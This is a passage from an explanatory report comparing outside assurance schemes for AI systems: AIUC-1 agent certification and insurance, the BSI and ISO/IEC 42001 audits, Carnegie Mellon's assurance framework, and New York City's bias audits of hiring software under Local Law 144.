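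For ordinary use, the shop could draw 5,000 conversations at random from last month's records and have people check every one. If the checkers were good at spotting failures and found none, the shop could reasonably say that its agent failed in less than 0.06% of that month's conversations. AIUC-1 has an optional requirement for ongoing monitoring of the agent's real answers, which can include this sort of sampling. Buyers would probably learn more about everyday reliability if that monitoring were mandatory than they would from another 5,000 attacks.

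No similar method exists for attackers, because nobody has a list of future attackers to sample from. A pass therefore shows only that the tested version resisted enough of these scenarios on the day to satisfy AIUC. The tests still have some value, because an agent that can't resist well-known attacks is clearly not ready to handle customers' money, and the quarterly retests can catch a model update that undoes an earlier repair. However, AIUC also updates the tests as new threats appear, so a change in the pass rate could come from the agent or from the tests. Running some of the same scenarios each quarter would make it easier to tell which had changed.

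### Zeltser's objections

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, raises three problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

He points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data and setting to include. The kitchen shop could certify an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours, then put the badge on a website where a different agent pays refunds. Fieldguide, which sells AI software to audit firms, similarly warns about vendors that certify a general chatbot but leave the agent their clients rely on untested.

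AIUC suggested to the Financial Stability Board that an agent be defined as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. The requirements AIUC released the same month don't include this definition. Adding it would be of limited help, because the shop's opening-hours assistant might well qualify as an agent. Publishing the scope of every certificate would help more, but UiPath's registry entry shows that AIUC-1 is far from doing this.

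Zeltser also objects that the vendor picks its auditor. Auditors want repeat business, and he says that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged trust in SOC 2, an older and widely used report on how companies protect data. The risk is real but not specific to AIUC-1, since the accountants' standard allows the same thing. The division of work gives some protection, because a lenient auditor can't make AIUC's attacks easier. The risk is greater for controls whose main evidence is a document.

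The third and most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC were strict, it would lose certification fees and have fewer insured customers, so it has a reason to pass agents that it should fail.

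According to Sigman, AIUC also helps clients repair their agents before it tests them. Under the accountants' standard, that is a self-review threat. If AIUC advised the shop to install a filter that turned out to be useless, AIUC's own testers would have to report the company's bad advice. The standard tells clients to keep records of their testers' independence, and AIUC's independence would be hard to document on this point.

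Some of the certified companies also helped write the standard. Intercom calls itself a founding technical contributor, and ElevenLabs contributes to the requirements for voice agents. These companies know their products' weaknesses better than most outsiders, so their help is probably valuable, but it also gives them a chance to influence the test they and their competitors have to pass.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC based its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

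Separate bodies could do some of these jobs. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the spread of inconsistent auditing standards is itself harmful and that boards should oversee the standards. AIUC consults a consortium of security leaders, which Sensiba puts at more than 250 members, but a consortium that gives advice is a much weaker check than a board that could overrule the company.

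AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can give many institutions the same false confidence at once. Both statements are to its credit, but they don't remove its conflict of interest.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Zeltser reports that AIUC's founders answer the third objection by arguing that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict. If AIUC certified a careless agent, it would earn a fee but then have to pay for the damage. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

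This is a good argument if AIUC itself pays claims, but public evidence suggests that other companies carry much, and perhaps all, of the risk. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) attributes the policy to "leading insurers", and Kvist uses the same words when he praises their confidence in the certificate. TBPN Digest describes the policy as backed by traditional insurers. ElevenLabs' own announcement doesn't name an insurer, state a payout limit or list exclusions.

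A company can sell insurance without carrying the risk. agentinsured-eu.pages.dev's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* explains one common arrangement, using the example of Armilla, another AI insurance specialist. At Lloyd's of London, groups of investors called syndicates provide the capital. A syndicate can authorise an outside firm, called a coverholder, to agree policies on its behalf within set limits. The coverholder earns a commission, and the syndicate pays the claims. AIUC may have a different arrangement, but the words "underwriting company" in its name don't establish that it carries the risk itself.

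As an invented example, suppose a policy costs £100,000 a year, AIUC earns a 15% commission, and a certified agent causes a £2 million loss. If AIUC carries none of the risk, it keeps its £15,000 and the insurer pays the £2 million. If it carries a tenth of the risk, it pays £200,000, more than 13 times its commission. The founders' argument depends on which case is closer to the truth, and AIUC could settle much of the question by publishing the share of the risk it carries.

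Even without a share, AIUC would suffer if insurers had heavy losses on certified agents. Insurers would raise their prices or stop offering the cover, and the certificate would then be worth much less. But this pressure is slow, because fees arrive at once while a lawsuit over an agent's bad advice could take years. Rating agencies also had reputations to protect before 2008, and they still gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later failed.

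The insurers are a better source of discipline because their own money is at stake. They can demand the full test results, refuse a client or insist on a repair. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests models before it agrees to cover them and turns down anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re, which insures both developers and users of AI, holds that no technical fix can fully remove the risk of errors. An insurer with this view can cover an agent that isn't safe, as long as it knows roughly how often the agent will fail and how much each failure will cost, so that it can set the premium.

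The same problem weakens the case for basing insurance on attack tests, which ElevenLabs says produce the risk profiles that insurers need. For the reasons above, a pass rate on chosen scenarios is not a failure rate in use, and it doesn't measure the size of the losses. An insurer could find that certified agents rarely fail but cause large losses when they do. It could also face many claims at once, because one bad update to a shared platform might affect thousands of agents on the same day.

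*AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), written after the company raised that amount, is more optimistic. Neely argues that insurance pricing disciplines companies faster than any framework document, and that nobody can use an agent that nobody will insure. He advises chief executives to ask who will underwrite an agent and what the policy excludes. ElevenLabs' customers still need answers to those questions, including whether the policy covers agents they built on the platform but never had certified.

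Claims records could eventually show whether the certificate predicts losses, which the tests can't. Insurers would have to cover enough certified and uncertified agents doing similar work to compare their losses. They would also have to allow for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate. The first policy went live only in February 2026, so there has been little time for claims to build up.

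## One certifier, four assessments: BSI

BSI, which audits agents against AIUC-1, also certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. On 14 October 2026 it launched three more assessments, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes. The four services examine different things, so they need different evidence:

| Assessment | What BSI examines | Criteria | Evidence | What the client receives |
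|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Interviews, observation, documents and records | An audit report and a three-year certificate |
| AI Risk Management Assessment | How a company manages the risks of one product, model or module | Two published frameworks for managing AI risk | Probably the product's risk assessments and controls | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |
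| AI Performance Assessment | A finished application built on a language model | Measures such as correctness and toxicity | Test results | An evaluation of results, strengths and weaknesses |
| Biometric conformity assessment (pilot) | A high-risk biometric system and its provider's quality management | The EU AI Act | Technical documents, quality records and sometimes the model and datasets | For now, help in preparing for the legal assessment |

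Suppose that, after its agent paid out £480, the kitchen equipment shop considers renting a ready-made agent from Larkhall AI, an invented company. Larkhall has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the shop wants to know how much it can rely on that certificate.

### The scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. The auditors study how Larkhall makes decisions, keeps records and checks its own work, and they don't need to query its agents to do so.

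Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI and was published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation body, NABCB, examines certifiers with a checklist that reproduces the clauses of both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

Larkhall proposes the scope, but the certifier must make sure it includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This makes it harder for a company to certify a harmless product and display the badge beside a risky one, which Zeltser warned about with AIUC-1. The certifier still has to judge which processes are significant.

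The scope must also cover connections to services outside it, such as a shared database or an outsourced business function, and the client must include these in its risk assessment. A certifier following NABCB's checklist would have expected the kitchen shop's risk assessment to cover its link to the returns system, which the penetration testers left out. The shop might then have noticed the danger, although the certifier wouldn't have tested it.

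### The statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 comes with a list of controls in its Annex A. A slide deck from BSI (2026) gives examples, including controls on the origin and quality of data, on testing, and on putting a system into use. An organisation chooses the controls that its risks call for and records the choices, with reasons, in a statement of applicability. Two entries in Larkhall's might read:

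> Larkhall includes testing before release because it updates its agents every month and a fault could reach every customer. It excludes the origin of training data because it rents its language models and trains none of its own.

The second entry is reasonable as long as it stays true. If Larkhall starts training a model on its customers' conversations, the reason for the exclusion no longer applies, and the company should revise the statement.

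Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls. The certifier has to confirm that Larkhall chose the controls needed for the risks it identified, and that the risk assessment reflects what the company really does. If both Larkhall and the auditors overlooked a risk, the corresponding control may be missing from a statement that looks complete.

NABCB even writes that the statement "defines the scope of certification". But certifiers must keep client information confidential unless they have told the client that they will publish it or the client has made it public, so the shop will probably have to ask Larkhall for the statement. It should be wary if Larkhall refuses.

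### How the auditors sample

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read Larkhall's policies, risk assessment and other documents, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether Larkhall follows its own policies and procedures and whether its management system works. They interview staff, watch people at work and read records.

Suppose Larkhall's policy is to release a new version of its agent only if it answers at least 95% of a set of test questions correctly. If the records show that version 7 was released with a score of 91%, the auditors record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. If the threshold had been 80%, version 7 would have complied. The auditors could question whether 80% was enough for the risks involved, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for them to apply.

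The auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Say Larkhall changed its agents 60 times last year and skipped the required test six times. If the auditors pick ten of the changes at random, they will miss all six failures when those six are among the 50 changes they didn't pick. The chance of this is:

> (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 32%

Larkhall could skip a tenth of its tests and still have nearly a one in three chance that the auditors' sample would include none of the skipped ones. Experienced auditors improve their odds of finding one by choosing the changes that look riskiest. NABCB's clause on gathering evidence calls for "appropriate sampling" without setting a number. NABCB also requires the auditors to warn the client at the closing meeting that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain, and to include a disclaimer about this in the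 report. The shop won't see the disclaimer unless Larkhall shares the report.

The time available also limits the sample. ISO's final draft of the rules bases the length of an audit on the number of people who work on the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors. A company with 20 employees and a million users might therefore start from a fairly short audit.

If an audit finds a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the client has fixed it before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the client's plan to fix it, so a newly certified company may still have known problems. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have taken part in the audit.

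Larkhall must say before the audit if it can't show the auditors something confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it can't audit adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

### Surveillance audits

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier does a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify, and a recertification audit in the third year. A surveillance audit can be narrower than the original audit. The auditors look at earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits, recent changes and how the client uses its certificate in advertising. Their report must identify the current version of the statement of applicability.

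Larkhall releases a new version every month, so around 12 versions may reach customers between visits. It has to tell the certifier without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. NABCB's text gives examples such as new owners, new managers, new sites and major changes to processes, but not a new language model. If Larkhall swaps models and follows its usual procedure, the change may not come up until the next audit, whereas AIUC would attack the new version within about three months.

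This schedule makes more sense for a management system than it would for an agent. The certificate covers a company's procedures for approving releases, which may stay the same for years.

The certifier can also investigate complaints, at short notice if necessary. It must suspend the certificate if Larkhall seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements. If Larkhall doesn't fix the problems in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

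### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from doing those clients' internal audits, even under another name. An auditor may point out that Larkhall's test records are incomplete but may not recommend a particular product to fix them. AIUC helps its clients repair their agents before it tests them, which these rules would forbid.

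The client still pays the certifier, so the commercial pressure Zeltser described in AIUC-1 audits remains, though the rules require certifiers to manage it.

Auditors need at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. The head of an audit team normally also needs experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition that can last until the end of 2027, three information security audits can count in place of three AI management audits. This was probably unavoidable because the standard is so new, but it means the person leading Larkhall's audit may know much more about information security than about language models.

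BSI brought together the British experts who contributed to ISO/IEC 42006, and it promotes the standard as a way to prevent a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It also profits from rules that its less established competitors may struggle to meet. But accreditation bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain check whether BSI follows the rules itself, and have accredited it to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. As far as AIUC's public documents show, no such body oversees its work on AIUC-1.

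### Reading a certificate line by line

NABCB's checklist sets out what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must contain. Larkhall's could look like this:

| Line | Entry (invented) | What the shop should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Larkhall AI Ltd, Leeds | The certificate covers this company, not its parent or its partners |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The year shows which edition the auditors used |
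| Scope | Development and operation of customer service agents at the Leeds office | If a team in another city builds the refund tool, that team's work may be outside the scope |
| Statement of applicability | Version 3 | The shop can ask for version 3 and check that it is still current |
| Dates | Effective 12 May 2026, expires 11 May 2029 | The certifier could have suspended the certificate since May |
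| Number | AIMS 0417 | The shop can use it to check the certificate with the certifier |
| Certifier | Name, address and mark | An accreditation symbol is optional, so the shop should ask who accredited the certifier |
| Notice | This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services | Larkhall can't present its agent as a certified product |
| Signature | The certifier's authorised signatory | Someone at the certifier takes responsibility for the document |

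The scope line deserves the most attention. It must not be misleading or ambiguous, but it can be accurate and still exclude the part that matters to a particular buyer. If the shop asks, the certifier must normally confirm the certificate's status and scope.

The certificate doesn't give an error rate, a number of tests or the version of an agent. The shop can infer that Larkhall had a working system for managing AI when the auditors visited, but not that the agent gets refunds right. Nor can it infer that Larkhall complies with the law, since under NABCB's text a certification audit isn't a legal compliance audit. The certifier won't pay for a bad refund either. It must have insurance or something equivalent, but this doesn't cover product liability.

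### Assessing one product

The AI Risk Management Assessment is closer to what the shop wants to know because it covers a particular product. According to Biometric Update, BSI assesses how effectively a company identifies, controls and manages that product's risks. The criteria come from ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute.

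Both documents offer guidance but neither sets a pass mark, so BSI must turn them into an assessment that a company can pass or fail. A buyer would need to see how it does so. International guidance on designing such schemes is still in draft. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists the draft as open for comment until 3 November.

Successful clients receive the BSI Mark of Trust, along with a certificate and a technical report. A customer could easily confuse this mark with the one for ISO/IEC 42001, which a company is not allowed to put on a product. Even the product-level mark means only that BSI was satisfied with how the company manages the product's risks, and good risk management can include accepting that an agent will sometimes be wrong.

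The AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models measures the answers themselves. BSI tests the finished application, including the client's documents, instructions, search and filters. The assessment can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of abuse, and whether summaries are good. BSI already had a service called AI Performance, which it described in August as assessing "models and datasets against defined claims". The new version applies to whole applications, as the Singapore pilot did.

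If the client defines the claims, the result depends heavily on which ones it picks. Larkhall might ask BSI to check that its agent answers delivery questions correctly and leave out refunds. A good result would also be weak evidence that the agent resists deliberate attacks, which aren't among the measures Biometric Update lists. The shop should ask for the claims, the test questions, the version tested and the scores, because a statement that BSI has evaluated the agent would be true whether the results were good or bad.

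BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. This shows that validation can help sell a product, but the result is less reassuring because the leaders did not say what they thought validation meant.

### The biometric pilot and the missing designation

A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal requirements. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that high-risk systems must undergo one before they go on sale or into service in the EU. For some of these systems, the assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to carry out these assessments.

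BSI's pilot covers remote biometric identification (such as picking a face out of a crowd), emotion recognition, and some systems that categorise people by their physical features or behaviour. A system that only confirms somebody's identity, such as a phone's face unlock, falls outside this high-risk category. BSI follows the procedure in Annex VII of the Act. It reviews the provider's technical documentation and quality management, and may also examine the model's capabilities and the datasets.

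A provider that passes the full legal procedure would get an EU certificate for its technical documentation and an attestation about its quality management. BSI can't yet carry out that procedure with legal effect, so for now its service helps companies prepare. BSI was still working towards designation as a notified body when it launched the pilot, and it doesn't appear to have been designated since.

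A customer might not realise this from BSI's advertising. *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* offers "accredited CE certification" (CE is the mark for products that meet EU requirements) and mentions neither the pilot nor the missing designation. BSI does have temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council, which it announced in March (BSI, 2026). Accreditation is a finding that an organisation is competent to do the work, while designation gives it the legal authority to do it. DEKRA, a German competitor, has announced accreditation but not designation.

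The EU has moved the deadline for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is still time to sort this out. A company that pays for the pilot now should ask BSI whether it will repeat the work after designation, and at what price.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't fill the gap. In a July webinar, BSI (2026) compared the standard with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The Act requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, which has no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001. It also requires procedures for managing data, but a company can leave out the standard's data controls.

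A newer standard, EN 18286, follows Article 17 closely. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the standard's British edition on 23 July and said that it provides a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. But a standard provides that presumption only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and the webinar two days earlier had listed EN 18286 as not yet cited. Unless the EU cited it in those two days, BSI's claim was premature.

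### Carnegie Mellon's framework

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organisation works, rather than what its product does, which is the subject of a performance test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), released in January by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a single framework meant to combine the two, which outside assessors could use on many kinds of AI system.

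They distinguish assurance from audit by scope, timing and purpose. An audit, in their sense, examines a system's outcomes, usually after launch, to find what is wrong. Assurance also covers the process that produced the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and helps the organisation to improve. It can include an audit.

Kim and colleagues say they borrow their distinction between "audit" and "assurance" from accounting, but it fits the accountants' general standard badly, because evidence about processes can count in any engagement under that standard. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. It helps to check what an assessor did before reading much into either word.

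The assessor first finds people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the project, from the original reason for using AI to the monitoring of the live system, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then applies a scoring guide called a maturity matrix, which divides each stage into topics, and grades every topic once for process and once for outcome. The possible grades are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading.

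One topic is whether the system suits the organisation. For the process grade, the assessor asks whether the team studied how people do the job today and got approval for any changes. For the outcome grade, the assessor asks whether the system fits the business in practice. A single grade would hide a case where the team researched the job thoroughly but still built something worse than the old method.

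The assessor finally gives the whole system one of four ratings:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to evaluate it.
2. It falls short of basic expectations in the industry.
3. It meets basic expectations, but there isn't enough evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

The first rating is a good idea because it stops a company from hiding its records and then calling the result clean.

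### What the two trials found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the project because they wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the tool's intended users. One of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for."

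The other system, still in testing at a public agency, was meant to help decide who gets housing assistance. Three teams had worked on it in turn, so knowledge had been lost. One of the seven people interviewed, who used the system, wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

Neither a penetration test nor a benchmark would have found any of this. The researchers conclude that assurance may be most valuable before building begins, which is close to what Majumdar and colleagues recommend for red teams. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because both trials covered projects that were already well under way or finished. Neither shows that an early assessment would have changed what the leaders did.

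The researchers also described the framework to six experts in 10-minute presentations and asked for their opinions. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable. Some warned that different assessors might reach different grades, a possibility the trials didn't test. One expert couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, so the group may have been unusually friendly.

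The biggest limitation, which concerns the framework's main idea, is that both trials tested its process half much more thoroughly than its outcome half. The researchers interviewed people but didn't collect the data, performance results or documents that would show the systems' outcomes. Without more access, an assessor who followed the framework strictly might have had to give both systems the first rating. The researchers also didn't speak to anyone from the affected communities, although these are one of their six roles.

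Kim and colleagues treat it as a widely accepted premise that a good process leads to good outcomes, and say that testing this would take long studies across many fields. The value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to a buyer like the shop depends on the same premise. It is plausible, and a company that never tests its releases is surely more likely to ship a bad one, but nobody in the trials measured how much difference a good process makes.

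NIST and the Carnegie Mellon centre that PwC sponsors both helped to fund the work. PwC provides outside assurance and could benefit from a conclusion that companies need it, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

The framework also conflicts with ISO/IEC 42006 over advice. The framework's assessors recommend improvements and return to check whether the organisation has made them, and two of the experts wanted an even closer partnership. Under the standard, a certifier may not recommend specific solutions. Larkhall could avoid this conflict by hiring one firm to advise it and another to assess it, but it would have to pay both to learn how its agents work.

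## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Larkhall AI could choose whether to seek a certificate, but some employers in New York City must have their hiring software audited. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers there from screening job applicants with certain kinds of software unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

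The law and the city's rules specify the minimum calculations for a bias audit, including the formulas, whereas a penetration tester and a client negotiate what to test. But employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and most of the law's problems stem from this.

### Which tools count, and who may audit them

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening applicants for a job or employees for promotion. The law doesn't cover programs that only transcribe interviews, or programs that search for people who haven't applied for a specific job.

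The city's rules read "substantially assist" narrowly. The employer must do at least one of these things:

- rely on the output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter

Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by combining a program's score with a recruiter's rating of each CV. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 51% of the decision, but not if it counts for 50% and never overrules the recruiter. The law also applies only if a computer chooses at least some of the inputs and how much each one counts, so it doesn't cover a scoring formula that a manager wrote entirely by hand.

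To count as independent, an auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, they also can't be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. As with AIUC-1, the company that needs the audit can choose who does it. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool for all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid one.

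The rules also leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can meet the minimum requirements with a spreadsheet of past applicants, without examining the software.

### Working out the impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. The auditor compares it with the rate for the group that did best:

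> Impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, and the men's is 1.

In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A company on either side of that threshold can win or lose a lawsuit. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though it might violate others.

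The ratio can also be imprecise. With 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the result is consistent with a large disadvantage for women or with none. With 1,000 of each, the interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.88. The rules don't require auditors to report an interval, and the city has set no standard for statistical significance.

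Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This can miss differences among the top scorers. If men and women are equally likely to score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if an employer that interviews only the top 5% interviews mostly men.

Auditors must calculate the ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. The combinations can reveal problems that don't show up in the broader groups, but some contain very few people. In one of the city's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. They make up 17 of more than 2,500 applicants, and the employer selected seven of them. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. Auditors may leave out the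 ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this group does, but they must explain why and still give the group's size and selection rate.

The same example contains a mistake. Its table of racial groups has 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, for an impact ratio of 0.97. Its table of combined groups has 395 Hispanic men and women, 172 of them selected, which would give about 0.84. The 13 extra applicants in the first table can't account for its 32 extra selections. If the city's own example can have this error, a small employer could easily publish a similar one, and readers would need both tables to catch it.

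The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer started using the tool. The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. They can ask for a different selection process, but this law doesn't oblige the employer to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

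### What the ratio leaves out

The required audit doesn't measure whether a tool predicts job performance. An employer that picked its interviewees by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, but would learn nothing about who could do the job. The audit also doesn't show why a ratio is low. Women could have the same low ratio because a tool marks them down for career breaks that don't matter, or because fewer of the women who applied have a licence that the job requires.

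The city heard this objection before it adopted the rules. A commenter in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* argued that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias and ignores whether the scores are valid. This is a good argument for requiring more than the ratio, but the ratio is still useful because a low figure shows the employer where to investigate, even if it can't show what the investigation will find.

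The ratio is also less sensitive to disparities when a tool rejects few people. If 99% of men and 90% of women pass, the women's ratio is 0.91, which is close to parity, yet women are ten times as likely as men to fail. The required calculations omit age and disability, although federal law prohibits discrimination on both grounds.

Some auditors add their own tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), from practitioners who have carried out audits under the law, argues that mathematical measures alone are not enough to prevent discriminatory outcomes. Its criteria draw on both the text of the law and the practitioners' experience of ethical risk assessment. Two employers may therefore both publish a "bias audit" even though one paid for a table of ratios and the other for a much broader examination.

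### What auditors said about the work

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024) between July and December 2023, after inviting 42. The interviewees generally liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. One called the law "the first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that helps later ones.

The people Groves and colleagues spoke to disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Several offered more than one of these services. Some thought an independent auditor could also give advice, while others thought this would compromise the auditor's judgement and refused to call themselves auditors. The researchers also heard that some employers had used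 another department in their own company as the auditor, which the rules appear to forbid.

Getting data was often the hardest part. The law places duties on employers, but the vendor usually holds the data, and confidentiality agreements can keep it from the auditor. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor. The same auditor said the guidance includes so little about sampling that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results."

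Other clients had no demographic records. The city doesn't let auditors guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some still inferred them from names. One client had no gender data and assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is about evenly split. An impact ratio based on that assumption would depend more on the assumption than on how the tool treated applicants.

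Another complaint concerned the statistics of comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. In ordinary discrimination studies, researchers choose the comparison group before they see the results. If an auditor instead picks the group with the highest rate out of 14 small groups, that rate is probably high partly by chance, which makes the other 13 look worse.

Software vendors and employers had pressed the city for a narrower definition of the tools covered, while civil society groups wanted it to drop the "substantially assist" test. The city kept the test, and auditors told the researchers that it created "huge loopholes". One auditor said the first obstacle was often a client asking whether an audit was worth the money.

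This evidence comes from a small group during the first months of enforcement, and some auditors who had published reports declined to take part. Auditors have a commercial reason to want the law to cover more employers, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the rules. The auditors' account of the data problems is more convincing than their account of who is to blame, because an auditor gains little by admitting how easy it would be to cheat.

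### A search of 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for published audit results. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search like job applicants. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

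| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had both documents. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude from this that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way the definition doesn't cover. It might also have had an audit and kept the results private, or put them somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

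The employers' replies support this explanation. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. One published report included a long disclaimer saying that, in the employer's opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, plus some leading internship providers and some employers already known to have published audits. It provides little evidence about employers such as warehouses and restaurants. Including employers known to have published audits may also have slightly raised the share of the sample with audit reports.

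The 18 employers had published 13 different reports, because some used the same vendor's report. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. The published ratios may not be representative of hiring software in general. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the student searches began.

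Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. A year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, while a published impact ratio of 0.6 could support a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues can't prove that this is why the published ratios look so good, but such a motive would produce this pattern. Reports also omitted about 20% of impact ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people.

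The two studies share two authors, so they aren't fully independent checks on each other. Their main recommendation still seems right. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and to require every employer to file its report in one public place. Researchers could then at least count the missing reports from employers known to use a tool.

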